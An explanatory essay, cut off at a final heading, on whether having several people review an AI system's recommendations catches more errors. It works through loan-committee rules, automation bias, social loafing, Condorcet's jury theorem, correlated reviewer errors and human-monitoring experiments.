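# Whether Reviewing AI Recommendations in Human Groups Adds Oversight or Only Delay

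## What group review of AI advice is meant to do

In group review, two or more people must consider an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. They may discuss it, vote on it or sign it in turn. Banks, parole boards, breast-screening services and police forces all use group review, and European Union law requires a two-person check of some face-recognition matches. Supporters hope that several people will catch errors that one person would miss. Sceptics answer that the reviewers all see the same machine output, rely on it and on one another, and take longer to reach the decision that one person or the machine alone would have reached.

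Banks, for example, had several people review loans long before they had AI systems to check. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a handbook from the US supervisor of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), lists four results that an automated credit system can produce: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. The automatic results don't require a person. The recommendations generally go to staff, and then one loan officer, several officers jointly or a committee decides.

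Suppose a bakery applies for a $150,000 loan to buy new ovens, and the system returns "recommended decline" because sales halved during four months of last year. The recommendation is wrong because a burst pipe had closed the shop. A letter from the insurer on page 30 of the application explains this, but the system processed only the monthly totals. The loan decision now depends on what the reviewers do with that letter.

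### Four forms of review

In a discussion to consensus, the members of a credit committee read the file and talk until they agree. Discussion is attractive because a fact that one member knows can change everyone's mind. If only one member has read the insurer's letter, the whole committee can still take it into account, provided that she brings it up and the others listen.

In a counted vote, each reviewer records a separate yes or no, and a fixed rule turns the votes into a decision. The rule affects which AI errors a single reviewer can correct. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the risk-management rules of the German financial supervisor, requires two approving votes for riskier loans, one from the sales side of the bank and one from the risk side. Where a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that nobody can outvote the risk side. Under a two-vote rule, either side can stop a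 bad loan that the AI system recommended approving, but both sides must vote yes to approve a good loan, such as the bakery's, that the system recommended declining.

In sequential sign-off, one person makes a decision and passes it with the file to a second person, who confirms or rejects it. Many banks arrange sign-off in levels, so that larger loans and loans to weaker borrowers go to people with higher approval limits. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), contrasts sequential checking with parallel checking, in which two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. According to the EDPS, sequential checking supports accountability and allows time for reflection, while parallel checking keeps the two people from influencing each other's judgment.

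Real procedures mix the forms. BaFin asks for two votes, but the second voter need not repeat the first voter's work. A plausibility check is enough, which includes examining how much the first vote is worth, and the bank may record both votes in one document. Formally this is a counted vote, but in practice it is close to a sequence. For the bakery, the outcome depends heavily on whether the second voter opens the file at page 30 or reads only the summary.

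The last form is escalation, in which a panel sees only the cases that the first reviewers disagreed about. When the two votes on a loan differ, BaFin requires German banks to refuse the loan or move the decision to a higher level. Escalation spares senior staff from reviewing routine files. But agreement closes a case even when the reviewers are wrong, so if both accept the recommendation to decline the bakery's loan, the panel never sees the application.

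### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's miscorrection of a colleague's surname. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when the writer types "form" for "from" and sends the letter because the spell-checker did not flag it. Escalation is the form of review most at risk because it depends on disagreement. Automation bias pushes the first reviewers towards the same answer, so a wrong recommendation can pass without any dispute to escalate.

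Involving more people is, by itself, a weak defence against undue trust in a computer's output. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. This happened even though a prosecution involves investigators, lawyers and a court.

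Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or answer on later judgments. A man who sees a used car advertised at $9,000 is pleased to get it for $8,000, though he would have valued it at $6,500 if he had seen no price. This can happen even if he doesn't trust the seller, and a loan officer can be anchored by a credit system she doesn't trust. If the system puts a bakery's risk of default at 18%, she may correct the figure to 14% when the file alone would have led her to 5%. Sequential sign-off is the most exposed to anchoring because the second officer sees both the system's answer and the first officer's, which the system has already influenced.

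Conformity is adopting or voicing the group's view against one's own judgment. Suppose six friends leave a cinema and five of them praise the film. The sixth, who was bored, agrees that it was rather good. She may have begun to doubt her own taste, or she may only want a pleasant evening. Discussion to consensus suffers most from conformity because it cannot end until everyone agrees, so the last person to object is delaying everyone else. The committee member who has read the insurer's letter may drop the point after two colleagues remark on how bad the sales figures look. Private votes before any discussion remove most of this pressure, though each voter has still seen the machine's recommendation.

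Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. When four people carry a sofa, each may lift a little less than they would with one partner, and nobody can tell who is doing it. Sign-off in sequence is again the most vulnerable. The first officer knows that somebody will check after her, the second knows that somebody has already checked, and a signature doesn't show how carefully either of them read. BaFin's allowance for a lighter second check is a sensible way to save work as long as the first voter checked properly. A large committee that counts votes runs a similar risk, because each member can expect the others to settle the matter.

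### The four results of a review

If a recommendation is either right or wrong, and reviewers either accept or reject it, a review can end in four ways.

| | Reviewers accept the recommendation | Reviewers reject the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI recommendation is wrong** | Error passed | Error caught |
| **The AI recommendation is correct** | Correct advice kept | Correct advice overruled |

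The top row gives two measures for wrong recommendations. Over-reliance is the share that people accept, and the catch rate is the share they reject, or one minus over-reliance. The bottom row gives under-reliance, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Each of these rejections is called a false override.

In an invented example, a bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A committee rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Its catch rate is 60%, its over-reliance 40% and its under-reliance 10%. The first two rates are shares of the 100 wrong recommendations and the third is a share of the 900 correct ones, so the committee rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones despite the lower rate.

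Not all researchers count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that ten used the simple count above. Another ten also considered people's answers before they saw the advice, and based their measures on cases where that first answer differed from the AI system's. The remaining two used a finer classification of whether the advice had helped or harmed. Suppose a loan officer had already decided to refuse the bakery before she saw the AI system's recommendation to refuse. Under the simple count, her mistake is over-reliance. The alternative excludes her case because she made the mistake unaided. A bank that wants to know how many errors get through needs the simple count, while a psychologist who wants to know how far the advice changed people's minds needs the alternative. Catch rates calculated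 by the two methods cannot be compared.

All of this assumes that somebody can find out which recommendations were right. That is often impossible with loans, because if a bakery is refused one, nobody can see whether it would have repaid. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using past cases with known outcomes.

### What to compare a group with

A bank that announces "our committee caught 60 errors" is comparing the committee with no review, which would catch none, so almost any review would look better. A clerk who decided each file by coin toss would catch about 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but would also reject about 450 good ones.

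A fair test compares the group's final decisions with those of one reviewer and those of the AI system alone, on the same cases. In the invented bank, the AI system alone makes 100 wrong decisions. Suppose that a single loan officer catches 50 of those errors but overrules 45 correct recommendations, which leaves 95 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the AI system alone. The committee catches the most errors, 60, but it passes the other 40 and adds 90 of its own, so it has the worst result, with 130 wrong decisions. The bank needs the AI system's result to notice that the committee is doing harm, and the single officer's result to avoid crediting the whole committee with catches that one person could have made.

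The second, practical danger is that human involvement may make decisions worse. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a growing body of research in which people working with an AI system often do worse than the system alone. The EDPS also lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as a flawed assumption about oversight.

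Comparing the group with the AI system by total errors can mislead, because some errors do more harm than others. In breast screening, a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall, so group review may be worthwhile even if it leads to many false overrides and catches only a few more cancers. The comparison should also cover only the cases that people review. The OCC notes that automated systems settle most unsecured loans without staff, so people see only the files outside the automatic limits. A system with an excellent overall record may do much worse on those files.

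### More eyes or shared blind spots

Committees let people pool their knowledge, which the OCC counts among their advantages. One member may understand bakeries and another insurance claims. The EDPS expects a second person to catch occasional mistakes and soften the first person's biases. Reviewing in a group may also make it easier to disagree with an AI. The EDPS observes that people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A loan officer who overrules the decline alone will be solely accountable if the bakery fails, while committee members would share the responsibility.

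Some reasons for group review have little to do with AI errors. BaFin requires banks to keep private ties between borrower and decision-maker out of lending, and a second signature makes it harder for an officer to favour a friend. Somebody must also be able to explain the decision afterwards. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* gives this as the reason a loan officer or credit committee still signs off on how a bank accounts for expected losses, even where AI helps produce the estimates.

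Group review protects against favouritism because two officers seldom have the same friends, but every reviewer sees the same faulty recommendation. If the screen shows the sales figures and hides the insurer's letter, three reviewers will tend to miss the letter for the same reason. How much a third reviewer adds depends on how often the reviewers make errors on the same cases. Adding reviewers also doesn't give them more authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories of support. Advisers had the power to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In those managers' offices, the same restrictions would have applied to a second adviser.

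The EDPS holds that a second reviewer strengthens accountability, while the OCC warns that committees can weaken it. The two regulators have different arrangements in mind, so their positions don't conflict. Two named people who each answer for their own signature are easier to hold to account than a committee whose minutes record only that it agreed.

None of these objections shows how large the losses are. A similar dispute arose over nuclear power plants after the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make a site less secure. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show a need to think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, social loafing might cancel the whole value of a second reviewer or only a tenth of it.

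Group review certainly adds delay, whether or not it improves oversight. The OCC says individual approval is typically faster and committees can slow a bank's response, but it doesn't recommend one over the other. The bakery may lose its price on the ovens while it waits for the committee's next meeting, and the wait is just as long if the committee then confirms the first officer's decision. BaFin lets banks require only one vote for loans they class as low-risk, which usually include standardised retail loans.

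## How much extra reviewers can catch, in numbers

Suppose that each reviewer catches a wrong AI recommendation with probability c, and that one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. If a single objection is enough to stop the decision, an error gets through only when everybody misses it. With n reviewers the chance of that is (1 − c)ⁿ, so the group's catch rate is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

At c = 0.5, one reviewer catches 50% of the errors, two catch 75% and three catch 87.5%. Each added reviewer catches half of the errors the others would have missed, so a fourth adds only about six percentage points.

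False overrides grow by the same formula. The single loan officer in the invented bank had c = 0.5 and overruled 5% of correct recommendations. If three such officers can each stop a decision, they overrule 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of correct recommendations. The table compares this rule with two others for the same three officers.

| Who decides | Errors caught (of 100) | False overrides (of 900) | Wrong decisions in total |
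|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One officer | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Three officers, any one can reject | 87.5 | 128.4 | 140.9 |
| Three officers, majority rejects | 50 | 6.5 | 56.5 |
| Three officers, all must reject | 12.5 | 0.1 | 87.6 |

The rule that catches the most errors also produces the most wrong decisions, because it overrides some correct recommendations, and these outnumber wrong ones nine to one. It is still the best rule if a missed error does much more harm than a false override.

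Under BaFin's two-vote rule, two voters with c = 0.5 catch 75% of wrong approvals, because either of them can stop an approval. They catch only 25% of wrong refusals, such as the bakery's, because both must notice the error.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

The usual mathematical argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right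 only 51% of the time, and whose majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

A majority of three catches an error when at least two members do, which has probability 3c² − 2c³. At c = 0.7 this is 78.4%, compared with 70% for one reviewer. At c = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as for one reviewer. At c = 0.3 a majority of three catches only 21.6% of errors, compared with 30% for one reviewer, and a majority of five catches 16.3%. The theorem works in reverse when c is below one half, because most members miss the typical error and a larger group makes it more likely that they will outvote those who noticed it.

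Reviewers can catch fewer than half of the AI system's errors and still be right most of the time overall. An officer who catches 30% of the bank's wrong recommendations and overrules 5% of the correct ones makes the right decision on 88.5% of files. A majority of three such officers is right on 91.5% because it rarely overrules correct recommendations, but it catches fewer errors than one officer does. A bank that tracked only overall accuracy would record an improvement. If the bank kept adding members, the committee would eventually accept almost every recommendation and be right on 90% of files, the same as the AI system alone.

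This difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who are usually right are presumably wrong more often than right on some kinds of task, such as trials in which the witnesses seem honest but lie. A later version of the theorem, described in the same entry, allows for misleading cases. It shows that as a group grows very large, its reliability approaches the probability that the facts point the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way. A convincing wrong recommendation is a misleading fact in this sense, and adding votes cannot remove it.

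### Errors that persuade everybody

The calculations so far assume that reviewers miss errors independently. Now let 40% of the AI system's errors be so plausible that they persuade everybody, while each reviewer still catches half of all errors. Each must then catch five sixths of the remaining 60%. If any of three reviewers can stop the decision, they catch

0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³) = 59.7%,

and not 87.5%. The second reviewer adds 8.3 points and the third only 1.4. No number of reviewers can catch more than 60%. An audit of each officer's record would not reveal the problem, since every officer catches half the errors in either case. The bank would have to check whether they miss the same ones.

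Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. In the invented bank, 5.5% of the recommendations that a single officer accepts are wrong. If three independent officers all accept a recommendation, the chance that it is wrong falls to 1.6%. But if 40% of the errors persuade every officer, the two extra reviews lower the chance only from 5.5% to 5.0%.

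### The effective number of reviewers

Statisticians describe this loss with the correlation r between reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The effective number of reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three reviewers with a correlation of r = 0.25 are equivalent to two independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a hundred reviewers are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. In the example with the plausible errors, r is two thirds, and the three reviewers are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones.

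The formula comes from averaging. If three officers each estimate the bakery's risk of default and the bank takes the mean, correlated errors cancel out less than independent ones. The effective number is how many independent officers would give an equally precise mean. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes the average of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

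The effective number of reviewers doesn't measure their competence. Three independent reviewers who each catch 30% of errors have an effective number of three, but their majority catches only 21.6%. Nor does the effective number determine the catch rate when any reviewer can stop a decision. If committee members copy their chair on two thirds of the wrong recommendations and work alone on the rest, and everyone, including the chair, catches half, r is again two thirds. But ten such reviewers would catch 66.6% of the errors, compared with 60% in the example where some errors persuade everybody. A low effective number is a sign of wasted reviewers, but a bank that wants to know its catch rate has to count the errors its reviewers catch.

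Measured correlations between reviewers' errors can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

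These judges were AI models, and people may differ more from one another. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset. Other AI panels also do somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. For the nine-judge panel, Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would raise the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 3.5. Adding similar judges could never raise it above 2.6.

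### Why a shared AI answer raises the correlation

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in a series of papers in the 1990s that shared information and other common causes typically make votes correlated, even if the voters don't influence each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and bars them from communicating. The advisers all read the same published figures, and if these make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will make the same mistake. Their judgments would also be correlated if they relied on the same theory or if the weather gave them all headaches.

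Secret ballots therefore solve only part of the problem. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish causal independence, where opinions do not affect each other, from probabilistic independence, where one person's opinion carries no information about another's. A secret ballot can secure causal independence, but opinions with a common cause become probabilistically independent only once that cause is held fixed. Among files with the same misleading evidence, one adviser's mistake reveals nothing further about whether the next adviser is mistaken, but each is likely to be. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's condition fails in many expert panels because voters learn about the truth through one shared body of evidence.

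An AI recommendation at the top of the file is another common cause, and an unusually strong one because it answers the question the reviewers must decide. It gives them all the same starting point. Otherwise, one officer might start from the sales figures and another from the insurance papers, and they might go wrong on different files.

A standard model of voting makes the effect calculable. Each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability k and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is k². Officers who copy half the time thus have a correlation of 0.25, and three of them are worth two. For a leader with a different accuracy a, the correlation is

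k²a(1 − a) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is the voters' accuracy after copying.

Suppose the AI system is the leader and is right on 90% of files, while each officer is right on 80% when she judges alone. If she copies the system half the time, her accuracy rises to 85%, and the correlation between officers across all files is about 0.18. But on the files where the system is wrong, she now catches the error only when she doesn't copy and also judges correctly, so her catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. Because that is below one half, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote will catch fewer errors than a single officer. A majority of three would catch 89.6% of the system's errors without seeing its answer, but only 35.2% after seeing it.

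Karge gives a limit of d / (1 + d) on how often voters can copy their leader, where d is the margin by which voters judging alone favour the correct option over the wrong one. Below the limit, a large enough group is almost certain to be right even when its leader is wrong. The officers' margin is 80% minus 20%, or 0.6, so their limit is 0.375. If they copy more often than that, each new member makes the majority less likely to catch an error. The model is crude because real reviewers presumably copy more on hard files, where errors are also more likely. Extra reviewers would then catch fewer errors than the calculation suggests.

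Discussion can help even when it raises the correlation between members' judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when members share what they know, their judgments rely on more similar sources, but each person's judgment also relies on more sources. If the member who has read the insurer's letter tells her colleagues about it, both r and c rise.

### Reviewers who slacken

The formulas also assume that c stays constant as the group grows, although social loafing may lower it. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear sites can backfire in three ways: they can add new faults that disable the whole system, they can rely on each other, and they can make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. He was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had led US authorities to send more guards to nuclear facilities.

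To quantify the slackening, Sagan assumes that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, as Bunn restates it in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn compares this with a milder assumption, under which each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness to 85% of its previous level. The table gives the guards' combined effectiveness, calculated with the formula for reviewers who can each stop a decision.

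| Guards | Each guard, minus 15 points | Whole crew | Each guard, times 0.85 | Whole crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

On Sagan's assumption, a crew works best with two guards, and a crew of five does worse than one guard alone. On the milder assumption, the crew improves up to five guards and then declines slowly. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the crew soon comes close to 100% and stays there. Bunn notes that nobody has published data on the size of the effect, and finds the milder curve more plausible because so many sites employ large guard forces. That is weak evidence, because it shows what managers believe about large crews, not how well the crews perform. Still, Sagan's curve collapses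 at six guards because it subtracts a fixed amount of effectiveness for each added guard, and it is hard to believe that a sixth loan officer would stop the other five from reading anything. Experiments that measure the loss of effectiveness in pairs are a better guide than either curve.

Real failures seldom show why reviewers missed an error. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash, but the reviewers may equally have worked from the same misleading drawings.

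In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tried to separate the effects of slackening and common-mode faults by simulating a site that hires guards whenever security falls short. Slackening alone made the hiring inefficient. The common-mode fault, which in this model meant terrorists infiltrating the guards, made security decline as the force grew. Loan committees have no close equivalent of an infiltrator, so the result applies to them only loosely. It does agree with the arithmetic above, in which a committee whose members slacken a little still catches more errors than one person does, but errors that persuade everybody limit what any committee can catch.

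### Which rule suits which error

The choice of rule depends on which mistakes are serious, how often reviewers notice them, and how much time each extra reviewer takes. Except where a row lists other values, the figures are for three independent reviewers who each catch 50% of errors and overrule 5% of correct recommendations.

| Kind of error | Suitable rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error does great harm and a false override does little | Any one reviewer can reject | Catches 87.5%, but overrules 14.3% of correct advice |
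| Both mistakes matter, and each reviewer catches at least half of the errors | Majority | Catches 50%, or 78.4% if each reviewer catches 70%, and overrules 0.7% of correct advice |
| Missed errors matter, and each reviewer catches only 30% | Any one reviewer can reject | Catches 65.7%, against 21.6% for a majority |
| A false override does far more harm than a missed error | All must agree to reject | Overrules about 0.01% of correct advice, but catches only 12.5% of errors |
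| 40% of errors persuade everyone who sees the AI answer | No voting rule is enough; at least one reviewer should judge before seeing it | Catches at most 60% under any rule if all see the answer first |
| Reviewers miss errors because they rely on one another | Few reviewers, each answerable for a separate check | On Sagan's figures, two guards do better than five |

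## Two people checking one automated system

In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether a second crew member catches the mistakes of an automated cockpit aid. They also measured how the aid affected people working alone, which gives a baseline. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on the project, describes how 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

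Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. Over eight flights, it handled 88 of 100 events correctly, stayed silent about six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so a glance at these would have exposed every error.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88. Students using it corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong, so one person's supervision added less than one correct response per 100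 events.

### Pairs against single operators

For the main comparison, Skitka recruited 144 students and formed 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one. In each pair, a random draw made one student the pilot and the other the co-pilot. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. Every crew made four flights with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

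On average, the crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and so caught only 46% of them, although the correct answer was on the screen every time. They also missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

The results rule out the large benefit that the simple formula predicts, but not a small one. If one person follows 54% of the wrong directives, two people who watch independently should both follow only 29% of them, or 1.8 of the six. With 48 crews of each size and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that wide, but it might have missed a gain of half an error.

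The pairs may have failed for several reasons. Both members had the same aid, and students working alone had stopped watching the gauges when it gave no alert. The arithmetic took up some of the co-pilot's attention. A co-pilot who noticed an error had to speak up in time, because the pilot could act without her consent. A bank would have a similar arrangement if a second loan officer sat in on decisions but had no vote. The experimenters did not measure how often each person checked the instruments, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

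Training helped more than adding a second person. Crews told only that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Crews told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. These crews followed 2.59, which means they caught 57% of the wrong directives, compared with 36% for the first group. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen had no effect.

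The training did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in 2000. A plausible explanation is that a wrong directive gives people an occasion to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses a problem. To catch its omissions, they have to watch the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

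NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell. The pilots flew in crews of two and still made automation errors, so the problem isn't limited to students. Skitka notes that the simulation had no control group of pilots flying alone. Without one, the study cannot show how much the second pilot contributed, although later papers often cite it as evidence that a crew does no better than one pilot.

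### Checking less because a partner is checking

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technische Universität Berlin had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings with the mouse. All 144 of the system's diagnoses were right, because the researchers wanted to imitate the high reliability that makes operators careless. Since there were no errors to catch, the researchers counted full checks.

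One group supervised the system alone. The researchers told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, that only the pair's joint performance mattered, and that a check by either partner would count for both. But the partners' computers exchanged no data. A partition separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk, and the researchers combined their records afterwards.

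Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Those who believed they had a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone began checking slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. A pair covered 125 diagnoses, since one partner sometimes made a check the other had skipped.

If the partners had worked as hard as people working alone, each would have skipped 22% of the diagnoses. Both would have skipped the same one only 4.9% of the time, so the pair would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added 13 checked diagnoses out of a possible 25, and the rest of the gain was lost to loafing. The partners also duplicated a lot of work, making 169 full checks between them to cover those 125 diagnoses.

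Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the 125 checks were not significantly more than the 112. A sample of 36 participants is too small to support that conclusion. The reported test result implies a margin of error of about 19 checks either way on the difference of 13, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to the full gain of 25. The evidence that each person checks less is stronger, and two earlier experiments by the Berlin group found the same effect.

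The loss of a quarter is somewhat larger than either Sagan or Bunn assumed for a second guard. Slackening is understandable here, because one careful person could have checked nearly everything and nobody would learn who had done the checking.

### Feedback on each person's work

If people make less effort because nobody can see their share of the work, measuring that share should help. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) tested this in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. Participants with a supposed partner checked the automation less than people working alone and more often missed an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller in a third group that also had a supposed partner but expected the researchers to track their individual performance and report it to them afterwards.

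*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) repeated the comparison in two experiments with automation that sometimes failed. People who shared the task and expected feedback only on the team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two such people combined did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

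How much harm the 25% does depends on how good one person already is. Suppose that somebody working alone finds eight failures out of nine. If each member of a pair finds a quarter fewer, that is six out of nine, and two such people working independently find

1 − (1/3)² = 8/9,

which is the same as one person alone. But if a person alone finds only half of the failures, each member of the slackening pair finds 37.5%, and the two together find 61%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the second person's contribution when the check is easy. Some pairs may also do worse than these figures suggest because both partners skip the same cases.

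A bank could apply the remedy by scoring what each officer checks and finds, not just the committee's decision. Telling people in general terms that they are accountable may not be enough. In an experiment with airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

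The Berlin experiments also tested only the expectation of feedback, during a single session. Employees who receive such reports every month might keep checking because the reports affect their careers, or they might learn that nobody acts on the reports.

### One check after another

Many double checks happen in sequence, as when one nurse calculates a dose and another recalculates it. How well this works depends on whether the second person sees the first person's result. Cymek and Manzey compared the two arrangements in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant where participants had several tasks at once, and Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When the second checker could not see the first checker's ratings, neither slackened. Second checkers who could see the ratings, which were nearly always right,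 checked much less and missed more defects. First checkers did not slacken in this arrangement either, presumably because a colleague would see their work. Pairs found more defects than single people in both experiments, so even a second checker who slackened was of some use.

The quality of the first check affects how hard the second person works. In a proofreading experiment that Cymek describes, people spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had already read it, but not if the colleague was less reliable. In another experiment, the first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws in copper parts. The second inspectors could see that this colleague missed flaws, and those who had heard that the colleague was highly experienced searched as successfully as those who had not.

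Cymek's experiments in 2024 removed the competing tasks. In each one, about 60 people searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see any of the first inspector's work.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw red marks around the targets that seemed to come from their partner but had been scripted by Cymek. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter there were none, although the images contained nine targets, as if a good colleague had suddenly tired. The table compares these results with those from the 2016 control room. Its last column assumes that each person performs as well as someone working alone and that the two miss cases independently.

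| Task | One person alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together | Two independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room, both check at once (diagnoses checked) | 78% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Image search, first result hidden (targets found) | 40% | 50% and 46% | 71% | 64% |
| Image search, first result visible (targets found in the last quarter) | 36% | 44% and 34% | 67% | 59% |

In the image search, a second person clearly helped. The task was hard enough that the first person left plenty for the second to find, and nobody had other work to do. The pairs did slightly better than the formula predicts because first inspectors found somewhat more than people working alone, though that difference could have been due to chance.

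The 67% in the last row may not hold for real pairs, because it combines second inspectors who had seen scripted marks with first inspectors whose real marks were never passed on. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen some correct marks in the last quarter too, and so might have searched the rest of the image less thoroughly.

Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks worked faster, spending 7.0 seconds on each image compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They also raised only 0.4 false alarms in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. They were apparently reluctant to add a mark to the work of a colleague who had seemed reliable. When second inspectors could not see the first result, a pair raised 3.0 false alarms, nearly twice the 1.6 for a person alone. Such an increase is usual when either person can raise the alarm.

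In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Here too, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The study included only pairs, so it doesn't show how either method compares with one person checking alone.

### When the first checker is a machine

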